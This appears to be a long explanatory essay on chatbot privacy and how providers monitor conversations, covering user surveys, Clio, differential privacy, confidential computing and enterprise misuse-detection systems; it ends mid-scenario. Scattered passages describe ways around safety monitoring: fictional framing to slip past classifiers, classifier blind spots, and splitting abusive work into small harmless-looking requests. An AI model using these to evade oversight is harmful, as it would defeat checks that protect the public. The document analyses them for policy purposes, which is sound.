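Most chatbot users in one survey thought a company employee could read their chats, but many had never heard of this before. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a month and asked about ten situations, such as "A user's chat history is read by the development company's staff". For each one, people said whether it could happen, whether they had heard of it before and how much it concerned them on a five-point scale. The last column below counts those who chose either of the two highest points.

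| Situation | Thought it possible | Had heard of it | Highly concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 99.1% | 75.8% | 9.0% |
| The company's staff read chats | 91.0% | 39.8% | 25.2% |
| The authorities use chats as evidence | 93.4% | 46.4% | 29.4% |

People who have never thought about human review are unlikely to write with a reviewer in mind. Many participants also misunderstood their settings. Only 28.9% knew they could stop a provider from training on their chats, and 7.1% had done so. Another 36% of the sample thought that opting out would remove what the model had already learned from them, which it does not. Almost everyone expected a deleted chat to disappear for good within a few days, although providers can keep it for 30 days, or much longer if it was flagged.

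Americans seem no better informed. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026 listed six facts about how companies store, review and disclose chats. Only 25% knew that courts and police can subpoena chats, and 43% knew none of the six facts. DuckDuckGo advertises its chatbot service as private, so it benefits from alarming results, and its sample included people who don't use AI. But *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) also found low awareness of privacy policies among 267 US chatbot users.

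People discuss sensitive subjects with chatbots even when they doubt that their chats will stay private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, 82% of whom called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. When asked whether their chats would stay private, they gave an average score of 40 on a scale where 50 was neutral. 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health. The true figures may be higher, since participants reported much less sexual roleplay than studies of actual chat logs have found.

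*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) cites an earlier survey, from 2024, in which people were more cautious and rarely shared information about their health or beliefs. People may have become more open since then, but the wording of the questions could also explain the difference. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT about migraines may not think of that as sharing health data.

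### Confiding in a chatbot as if it were a therapist

Some users assume that the law protects their conversations with chatbots. In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 US adults who used a general chatbot for mental health support at least once a month (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). Seven believed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or similar rules covered their chats. One had signed confidentiality forms with therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms of service contained the same promise. Seventeen of the 21 had only vague ideas about how companies stored or used what they wrote.

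About half described therapy as too expensive or otherwise out of reach. One college student with a part-time job had wanted a counsellor but couldn't afford one. A warning that chats are not confidential may be accurate and still leave people in this position without an alternative.

Ten of the 21 users withheld or disguised details. One woman asked the chatbot to tell a story about a 65-year-old character in a book and then discussed her own problems through the character. This protects her privacy, but attackers also wrap requests in fiction to get past classifiers. Making a monitor more sensitive to fictional framing could therefore flag more people who are only trying to stay anonymous.

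The other eleven took no precautions. Some trusted the company, and others thought precautions were pointless. Seven of them recognised that sharing could harm them but put immediate relief first. People can therefore keep using a system because they trust it, feel resigned or need the help, although 21 interviews are too few to estimate how common each reason is in the population.

Correcting users' belief that a chatbot resembles a therapist might not change much about what they tell it. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026), another 21 US users described chatbots they had experienced as empathetic. Most did not think the software cared about them, but they still told it more than they otherwise would have because its answers were helpful and seemed to show an understanding of their situation. About half wanted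 to know who could access their chats.

### One conversation, three recipients

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, people judge a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. This helps explain why they can share a secret willingly and still object to where it goes next. A patient, for example, expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Tran and colleagues list five things that define a flow: the kind of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the conditions of the transfer, such as consent or confidentiality.

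Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is drinking heavily and has thought about hitting his brother. An automated safety check might score the message and then discard the score. This is similar to an email provider's virus scan, which few people regard as someone reading their mail. The comparison is weaker if the provider keeps the score under his name or sends the chat to a person when the score is high.

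That person might be a contractor who rates the quality of the chatbot's answers. If the man thinks of the chat as therapy, letting a stranger read it breaks the norms of therapy, even if the provider has removed his name. If he thinks of it as a customer service call, he may expect the provider to record it and check its quality. People can use the same chatbot for both purposes, so the provider and the user can easily disagree about which norms apply.

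A report to the police can fit the norms of therapy better than the contractor's quality check does, because many therapists have a duty to warn and patients can learn about that duty before they start. The man's remark is probably too vague to trigger it. If he had named a day and bought a weapon, the case would be different, and the brother's safety would count as well as the man's privacy.

Tran and colleagues tested the theory by giving each participant 30 short stories in which a user's ChatGPT conversations were shared. The stories varied who received the chats, for what purpose, and whether the user had been asked for consent or told about the sharing. Participants rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100. A story with every protection, in which a hospital received anonymised chats with the user's consent, scored about 41, below the midpoint. Not telling users lowered the score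 by about 4 points, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2.

The recipient and purpose made no detectable difference to how acceptable participants found the sharing of chats. They judged sharing with a government agency no less acceptable than sharing with a hospital, and sharing to fight terrorism no more acceptable than sharing for personalised advertising. This doesn't fit well with contextual integrity, which predicts that the recipient should matter. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of chats. Participants might also have stopped noticing details after reading many similar stories. The stories covered sharing with other organisations, not a provider's own safety checks, so the study doesn't show whether users would prefer a classifier or a contractor to check their chats.

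Telling people about the collection scored about as well as asking for their consent. This result is more useful to providers because they can't make monitoring depend on consent, but they can give everyone a clear notice.

### Searches after June 2013

The best evidence that surveillance deters lawful reading predates chatbots. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, showing that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia remained legal, so a fall in readers of those articles would suggest that people had become afraid to look.

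Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted the monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Average views fell by nearly a fifth after the June 2013 disclosures, from 2.78 million a month to 2.25 million. This comparison could hide a decline that was already under way, so Penney also fitted separate trends to the months before and after the disclosures. Views dropped immediately by over 30%, or by just under 25% excluding the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during two conflicts in Gaza. Excluding that article, monthly views had been growing by about 41,000 each month before the disclosures and fell by about 26,000 each month afterward.

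However, English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views that June, which leaves only about ten percentage points specific to the sensitive articles. The finding of a lasting decline also depends on excluding the Hamas article. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 might have temporarily raised interest in terrorism, which would make the later fall look larger. The study is good evidence that views of the sensitive articles dropped suddenly, but weaker evidence that the decline lasted.

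Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar effect in Google searches. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, reports that American searches for terms such as "dirty bomb" and "CIA" fell by 5%. According to Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, users in the main US trading partners also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder". That result is the most relevant to chatbots because people with eating disorders had little reason to fear an anti-terrorism agency but still seem to have avoided the subject.

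Monitoring might deter people from using chatbots more than it deterred them from using search engines. A reader can open a Wikipedia article without an account and without explaining why, whereas a chatbot conversation often includes the person's reasons. OpenAI also now refers some users to the police. The effect could instead be weaker, because a chatbot gives personal help that is harder to replace and because people didn't all learn about chatbot monitoring in the same month. The 2013 studies therefore make some deterrence likely, but their percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT.

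### Do people hold back from chatbots?

Most direct evidence on chatbots comes from self-reports. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) covers women who ask chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Nine participants worried about government access to sensitive chats, including those about abortion. Safe and Trusted AI, a British research training centre, reports that such fears were particularly common in states with more restrictive abortion laws. Other participants saw little risk, and one described herself as "just a normal human being" asking about health.

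*User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (2024), an earlier interview study, also found that feeling watched could make people hold back. One man asked a chatbot for help with a pay rise and then worried that it might contact his boss.

Experiments can separate the effect of being remembered from people's general worries. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), some participants talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a stranger and others to one that claimed to remember them. When the first session asked about emotions, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger chatbot. Deleting chats sooner might have a similar effect, but the experiment changed how the chatbot introduced itself, not whether a company could read the conversation.

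Several findings suggest that people who know more about data handling mostly keep using AI tools. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of chatbots in group chats on services such as WhatsApp and Discord, where even highly aware users typically kept using the chatbots because they were useful. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) found that in organisations with a policy on using ChatGPT, employees who better understood its data handling did not use it significantly differently. *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, a survey by the marketing site Exploding Topics, found that 65.8% of people said they would not use AI less over privacy concerns, though some might be more careful.

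These results don't rule out deterrence, because someone can use a chatbot just as often but stop mentioning an illness. Most of the studies also recruited current users, so they would miss anyone monitoring had already driven away. People who believe their chats are confidential have no reason to hold back yet. Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some users to censor themselves and others to disclose too much.

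Nobody appears to have published a study of chatbots comparable to Penney's. OpenAI could use its own data to compare how often people discussed depression or violent thoughts before and after it published its police referral policy in April 2026, with subjects such as cooking as a control. A fall only in the sensitive subjects would suggest that the policy had deterred people, although news about the Tumbler Ridge shooting could have had the same effect.

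### What businesses would not accept

Businesses reacted more clearly when Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models in June 2026. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of them, according to CX Today, and banks, healthcare providers and law firms found they could not use them for sensitive work. Their main objection was to Anthropic storing proprietary or regulated data at all. Some also had rules about who may see client records or non-public information, so it was a problem for an outside reviewer to open a flagged conversation.

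The GDPR has no general ban on keeping data for 30 days, so CX Today overstates the case when it describes such storage as a violation. A law firm can still refuse such storage because it promised its clients not to leave copies with outside companies. Monitoring can also benefit businesses. Anthropic said that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and that this was hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

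Microsoft's restriction is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the company gave up some use of a leading model. But it is evidence about a company's duties and commercial secrets, not about how its employees feel when they type prompts. Negotiating customers also have a reason to make their objections sound as firm as possible.

Anthropic announced a change less than three months after introducing the rule. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative and would not charge for it. Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and the company was preparing for an expected stock market listing. OpenAI had announced its own zero-retention plan the month before, so dissatisfied customers could switch to OpenAI.

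PYMNTS reports that the June rule still applies to subscribers without an enterprise plan, who did not get the same concession. The rule changed little for most of them, but they had no contract to renegotiate, and one person who cancels a subscription has little influence on the company. A therapist in private practice who uses a personal plan may owe patients the same confidentiality as a hospital, but can't get the hospital's terms.

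## Can providers study use without reading conversations?

Providers can have software read conversations and show staff only what large groups of conversations have in common. They can use this approach, called aggregate analysis, to learn, for example, how many people ask for medical advice or whether a new feature attracts spammers. It also avoids some of the human review that a quarter of surveyed UK users found highly concerning.

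### How Clio works

Anthropic published Clio, the tool mentioned earlier, in December 2024. Suppose a nurse asks Claude to improve her CV for a job at a particular hospital. As Anthropic describes the process, Clio handles her conversation in six steps:

1. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, notes features of the conversation, such as its language and the task. Its instructions tell it to omit names, places and other identifying details, so it might write that the user wanted help with a job application.
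2. A second program converts that sentence into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A standard statistical method then groups sentences with similar numbers, so the nurse's conversation joins others about job applications.
3. Clio drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, reads 50 summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title and a two-sentence description, again under instructions to leave out private information.
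5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio sorts the remaining groups into broader categories, which analysts browse as a map or a tree.

Analysts might see a group called "Help with CVs and job applications" and its size, but not the nurse's name, hospital or words. Anthropic estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, a billion conversations would have cost nearly half a million dollars, so providers have a good reason to analyse samples.

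### Testing accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as possibly harmful. They judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations in which the summary left out one of several topics. They also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

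A second test used 19,476 conversations that Claude had written in 15 languages and on 20 subjects, so Anthropic knew the correct subject of each. Clio formed its own small groups and then matched them to the 20 subjects. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did almost equally well in every language. On a similar set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Claude tended not to write convincing harmful conversations. Real users write less tidily than Claude, so both figures may be too high.

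To test privacy, Anthropic ran 5,000 real conversations through Clio. A model rated the text at each stage from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Anthropic counted text that scored 1 or 2 as private. About 10% of the original conversations were private by this standard. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary and to zero in the final group descriptions. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

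The final result is probably based on few descriptions. Anthropic's cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per group, and at that size 5,000 conversations would form only about 50 groups. Even if none of 50 descriptions contained a leak, the true leak rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. Clio produces thousands of descriptions when it analyses a million conversations, so a much lower rate could still expose someone.

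### What Clio found

The million conversations mentioned earlier were a random sample from the free and Pro versions of Claude in October 2024. Anthropic reported that nearly 6% concerned business strategy and operations, in addition to those about programming and education. Clio also found thousands of smaller groups of conversations, including ones where people wanted dreams interpreted, crossword hints, or the number of r's in "strawberry". In a separate sample of about 2.3 million conversations, those in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about care for the elderly.

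Clio also helped find coordinated abuse. Besides the spam network described earlier, Anthropic found many accounts using the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups texts by meaning, it can bring together prompts that a search for identical wording would miss. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, which its rules forbid.

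Anthropic then used Clio on a sample of 500,000 conversations to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. A model rated how worrying each conversation was. For each group of conversations, Anthropic compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 out of a possible 1.

The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and job seekers' CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. The classifiers had also often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in one group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. This comparison treats the model's rating as correct, so it cannot reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

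Anthropic has since used Clio in larger studies. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper on a similar tool, reports that Anthropic ran Clio on more than four million conversations to learn which work tasks people bring to Claude. That study was the first of the Anthropic Economic Index reports. The September 2025 report compared countries and US states and included business traffic from the API. The 2024 study had left out business customers, and Clio could not yet analyze use by location.

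### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

OpenAI used fixed categories instead of generating them with software. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. The sample excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who had opted out of training, said they were under 18 or had not logged in.

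An internal tool removed personal details from the messages, and GPT-5-mini then labelled them, using up to ten earlier messages as context. It chose the labels from lists, the longest of which had 333 work activities. None of the researchers saw a message. To check the labels, they compared the model's choices with those people made on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, had read some of their own users' conversations to check Clio.

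A fixed list of labels protects privacy better than written descriptions, because a label such as "computer programming" cannot contain anyone's name. But only a tool like Clio can discover a subject that nobody expected, which OpenAI's model would have to classify as "other".

The researchers also wanted to compare people in different jobs. A vendor supplied employment data from public sources for about 130,000 users inside a "clean room", a system that combines two parties' data without letting either see the other's records. Six of the researchers and the partner company had to approve each calculation, and the system returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. If the sample had included 99 anaesthetists, they could have appeared only in a broader group, such as medical professionals.

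Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. That figure may be too low because the study excluded deleted chats and users who opted out of training, and people who discuss private matters seem more likely to do either. The study also excluded banned accounts, so it provides little evidence about misuse.

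### Why "no one read it" is not a guarantee

Keeping staff from reading conversations protects users from curious employees, but the provider usually still has the original text. Researchers can also follow particular people without reading what they wrote. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an earlier OpenAI study, used classifiers to sort conversations without human review and linked heavy voice users' survey answers to their ChatGPT use through a user identifier.

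Clio's protection also depends on how well a model follows instructions. Liu and colleagues point out that a method that works with today's model may fail with a later one. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) cites research showing that summaries protected in this way can leak private information.

Removing names protects people only partly. A study of donated chat histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), removed names and contact details on participants' own devices. It acknowledges that no automatic method reliably removes mentions of life events, workplaces and other people.

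Minimum group sizes have a different weakness, which is that comparing two reports can reveal information about one person. Suppose a provider reports that 120 employees of a company discussed depression with a chatbot. One employee then closes her account, and an otherwise identical report gives the number as 119. Both groups are large enough to publish, but anyone who compares the reports and knows who left can infer that she discussed depression.

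### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to results, so that each result is almost as likely with one person's data as without it. The formal definition is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the analysis, including its random noise. D and D′ are datasets that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible results. ε (epsilon) limits how much that record can change the probabilities, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, and it can be zero. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one record can make a result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. The guarantee holds whatever else an outsider knows.

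A provider can protect a count by adding Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero but occasionally large. If each person can change the count by at most one, the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. The noise's standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √2 times the scale, or about 1.4 when ε = 1. If one person can add ten conversations, the provider needs ten times as much noise to hide that person, which raises the standard deviation to about 14. The table shows the range in which the published count would fall 95% of the time.

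| True size of group | Each person adds at most 1 conversation | Each person adds at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,997 to 2,003 | 1,970 to 2,030 |
| 5 | 2 to 8 | −25 to 35 |

The published size of a group of 2,000 is useful with either amount of noise, because an error of 30 is only 1.5% of the total. For a group of five, the larger noise may make the published size negative, and even with the smaller noise a reader could not tell whether the group had three members or seven.

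Each additional result about the same people weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. A provider that publishes ten such counts has a total ε of 10, unless it adds more noise to each.

### What the guarantee costs

Google researchers built Urania to give conversation summaries this kind of guarantee. Like Clio, it summarises each conversation, turns the summary into numbers and groups similar summaries. It adds noise when calculating each group's centre and counting its members, then drops groups whose noisy count is too low.

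Urania also withholds conversations and their summaries from the model that writes the description, so that model cannot repeat private details from them. Another model samples conversations from the group and picks up to five keywords for each from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the description.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared it with a simplified copy of Clio because Anthropic has not published Clio's code. The table gives the total ε for four settings, summed over the separate steps. It also shows the most that one conversation could change the likelihood of a result, ignoring δ, and the share of the Clio copy's topics that Urania covered.

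| Total ε | Largest change in likelihood | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 24 million times | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million times | 46% |
| 8 | 3,000 times | 27% |
| 5 | 150 times | 8% |

Without any noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the loosest and strictest settings. The middle column gives upper limits on leakage, and the real leakage may be far smaller. But even the strictest setting gives a much weaker privacy guarantee than ε = 1 would, and it loses most of the topics.

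The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", from which an analyst would learn almost nothing about the request.

A model acting as judge nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because both tools averaged below 1.4 out of 5 in a separate rating. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would have noticed the lost detail more.

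Google has since used Urania on real conversations with a much stronger privacy guarantee. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images. The total ε was at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely. Random sampling probably helped keep ε low, because most conversations never entered the analysis. After the researchers dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations, about 830 groups remained, on subjects from restaurant menus to pictures edited to make people look bald.

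The researchers could not check the labels by reading conversations, so they treat their results as approximate. They also did not examine the images users uploaded, so if someone uploaded two pictures and wrote "make this look like this", Urania had almost no information about the request.

Both Google studies protect each conversation separately, not everything one person has written. In the second study, the guarantee would weaken to ε = 1 for someone with 25 conversations in the data. Razeghi proposes limiting each user's total contribution before adding noise, which protects all of that user's records together. The method counts concepts chosen in advance, so a provider could use it to compare one month with the next but not to discover new subjects. Razeghi tested this protection on product and restaurant reviews, not on chatbot conversations. *SHIP* (2026), which addresses the same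 problem, compares five methods that offer differential privacy.

### What groups can and cannot show

Aggregates work best when many people do the same thing. They can show that more users are asking for legal advice, or that hundreds of accounts have started sending similar prompts. A safety team can use them to discover a new kind of misuse that it doesn't yet have a classifier for.

Rare misuse is much harder to see. If one conversation in a million involves serious misuse, as in the earlier example, a provider with a minimum group size of 50 would need to analyse about 50 million conversations to expect enough cases to form a group. Even then, the cases would have to resemble each other and come from enough different accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

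Better software cannot remove this limit under differential privacy. Suppose a provider builds an alarm for plans to poison people, and it goes off 1% of the time when the data contain no such plan. If the alarm is differentially private with ε = 1, adding one poisoner's conversation can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. An alarm that reliably detected the conversation would reveal that the conversation was in the data, which the privacy guarantee rules out.

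The absence of a suspicious group also does not prove that nobody is misusing the model, since abusers can vary their requests or send few of them. Anthropic does not say how many groups Clio forms, because abusers could use the figure to estimate how much traffic they could send unnoticed.

A group of conversations also does not identify the accounts involved. Staff can learn what to look for from a title such as "write phishing emails to bank customers", but they need the original records to find out who sent the requests.

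### From a group back to accounts

Anthropic can make that link because it runs a separate version of Clio for safety work. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that a few authorised staff can trace this version's results to individual accounts. According to the original paper, the safety version also omits the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, so the privacy test's reassuring results do not apply to it.

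Safety staff look for groups with descriptions that suggest rule-breaking, such as "incite hateful behavior". A few staff may then read the conversations in a secure system and decide whether to remove the accounts. This version covers consumer chats and some API traffic, but not traffic from trusted organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic has not published how large or how worrying a group must be before staff trace its accounts.

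A reasonable rule would be to trace accounts only when the group's description itself refers to prohibited conduct. Phishing emails would meet that test, but questions about abortion would not, even if some of the people asking lived where abortion is illegal. Tracing in the EU would also have to comply with the GDPR.

Staff should also read some of the conversations before acting against anyone. In Anthropic's test, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their group. In a group of 2,000, that would be about 60 conversations, so banning every account in it could punish dozens of people for something they had not done. This risk is a good reason for Anthropic's rule against automatic penalties.

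Aggregate analysis can reduce how many people read conversations. But if a provider also wants to trace accounts, it needs stored records, so aggregate analysis does little to reduce how much it stores.

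## Can misuse be detected in data the provider cannot read?

Software can search conversations for misuse even if none of the provider's employees can open them, but the software has to read the text. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced systems for business customers that work this way, after many firms objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. How much privacy these systems offer depends on where the text becomes readable and who controls the software that reads it.

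### Customer-managed keys

A business customer can encrypt its stored prompts with a key that it keeps in its own cloud account. The provider's systems must then request this customer-managed key whenever they open the data. The customer can log these requests, and can make the stored copies unreadable by withdrawing the key. OpenAI accepts keys held with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Such a key protects data on a disk, for example from a thief who copies the disk or an employee who browses the files. But the software has to decrypt a prompt before a model can answer it or a classifier can score it, and an administrator who controls the machine could then copy the text from memory.

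### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to keep even that administrator out. Meta uses it in Private Processing, which it announced for WhatsApp in 2025. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, but a phone may need Meta's servers to run an AI model on them. Suppose a woman wants a summary of 60 unread family messages about her mother's operation:

1. The processor in Meta's server sets aside an isolated area for the AI software. Other programs on the server, including the administrators' tools, can't look inside.
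2. The processor encrypts whatever this area writes to memory, using a key that stays inside the chip. Anyone who copies the memory gets meaningless data.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the area and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed proof is called remote attestation. Changing one line of the software would change the fingerprint.
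4. The woman's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved versions kept by an outside company. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone and the isolated area agree on a temporary key that Meta doesn't have. The phone encrypts the messages with it, and the software decrypts them, writes the summary and sends it back encrypted.

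A provider could protect a stored log in a similar way. The customer's key service would hold the key to the log and release it only to a scanner with an approved fingerprint. The scanner could then read a month of prompts, but the service would refuse an employee's request for the key.

The woman still has to trust several parties. The manufacturer must have designed the chip well and kept its signing keys secret. Someone competent must have examined the approved software, because attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless. If an approved version sent suspicious messages to Meta's staff, the attestation would still be valid. She also relies on the WhatsApp app, which Meta wrote, to carry out the checks on her phone.

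Physical attacks are another weakness. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory. It extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors, including signing keys that would let an attacker forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a remote hacker couldn't carry it out, but the company that runs the data centre could.

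### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced the first version of this system on 1 September 2026. A customer can keep the activity data used for monitoring in its own cloud account, under its own keys and access rules. Automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons. The customer's staff review whatever the systems flag.

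The system entered public beta on 23 November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must keep prompts and answers from the Mythos and Fable models for 30 days. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans them for 15 minutes. Anthropic also receives an alert if the software finds something, but can't open the related data. In September, the company had mentioned only the customer as a recipient of these alerts.

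Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the alert, called a Safety Case, lists the harm category, the case status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

That review may be difficult. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored records, which Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data", can include the model's reasoning and that the customer's staff can't read them directly. The team can presumably use the identifiers to find the same conversations in the company's own application logs, but a company that keeps no such logs might receive an alert about a conversation that none of its staff can read.

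Which company runs the scanner depends on how the customer buys Claude. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. Neither Anthropic's nor the cloud provider's staff can review the content. Support for Microsoft's platform is still to come.

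On Anthropic's own platform, the new system doesn't cover uploaded files, which ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) also excludes, or sessions with Anthropic's hosted agents. The API doesn't reliably block these features, so a programmer can use one without noticing that the promise no longer applies. The customer also pays its cloud provider for storing, reading and moving the data.

Anthropic's temporary ZDR exemption for the Fable models was meant to last until this system was ready. When the exemption ends on Bedrock, AWS will keep all of these customers' traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. For several months, Anthropic accepted the monitoring gap it had cited as the reason for requiring storage. This was defensible for banks and other customers it knew well, but it suggests that Anthropic doesn't think it needs stored prompts from every customer.

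### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed on 19 August, looks for patterns across related requests. When it finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can use the type and severity to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff still can't open the conversation.

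In the preview, customers could store the content themselves or leave it with OpenAI under their own keys. OpenAI began the rollout in September, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). It had promised a technical white paper for the same month, and its developer documentation now refers to an appendix of that paper.

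The documentation differs from the preview. It calls the version with storage at OpenAI "Private Retention" and describes encrypted logs on servers that OpenAI manages, but does not mention the customer holding the keys. It rules out human review of the logs unless the law requires such review. It also says that OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of requests, which is much less than the full 30 days that Anthropic keeps. A smaller log is better for privacy, but it can miss parts of an attack made up of harmless-looking requests.

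OpenAI can also require Private Retention. After written notice to a customer, it can make a model unavailable to them under ZDR and keep their content in these logs instead.

The usual exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse still applies, so the system can pass some content to OpenAI's staff. Customers have to trust that OpenAI uses this ability only for those images.

### OpenAI's Private Inference

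In both monitoring systems, the model still has to process readable prompts. OpenAI is trying to protect the text at that stage with Private Inference, which uses confidential computing. OpenAI showed it at its September developer conference, and on 25 November chief executive Sam Altman announced a trial with selected customers.

OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design, the participants, the price or a launch date, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*. It is therefore not yet clear which chips customers must trust, whether they can check the attestation themselves, or where safety classifiers will run. A classifier inside the protected area could read the prompt and send out only a score. Without one, OpenAI would have to judge misuse from metadata such as the account, the time and the volume of requests.

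The table compares the systems as of early December 2026. The two middle columns show the two ways to store data for OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

| | Anthropic's safeguards | OpenAI: customer storage | OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI: Private Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Public beta | Rolling out | In documentation | Closed trial |
| Who stores prompts | Customer | Customer | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
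| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer | Customer, according to the August preview | Not disclosed |
| What software scans | 30 days of prompts and answers | Related requests; period not stated | Flagged requests and a sample | Not disclosed |
| What the provider receives | Alert and metadata | Type and severity | Type and severity | Not disclosed |
| Who reviews content | Customer | Customer | Customer, from its own records | Not disclosed |
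| Who can act | Customer, Anthropic, cloud provider | Customer, OpenAI | Customer, OpenAI | Customer, OpenAI |

### When someone steals an employee's key

Suppose a thief steals an API key from a bank employee and uses it at night to build a cyberattack in 20 small steps. Each request looks like ordinary programming.

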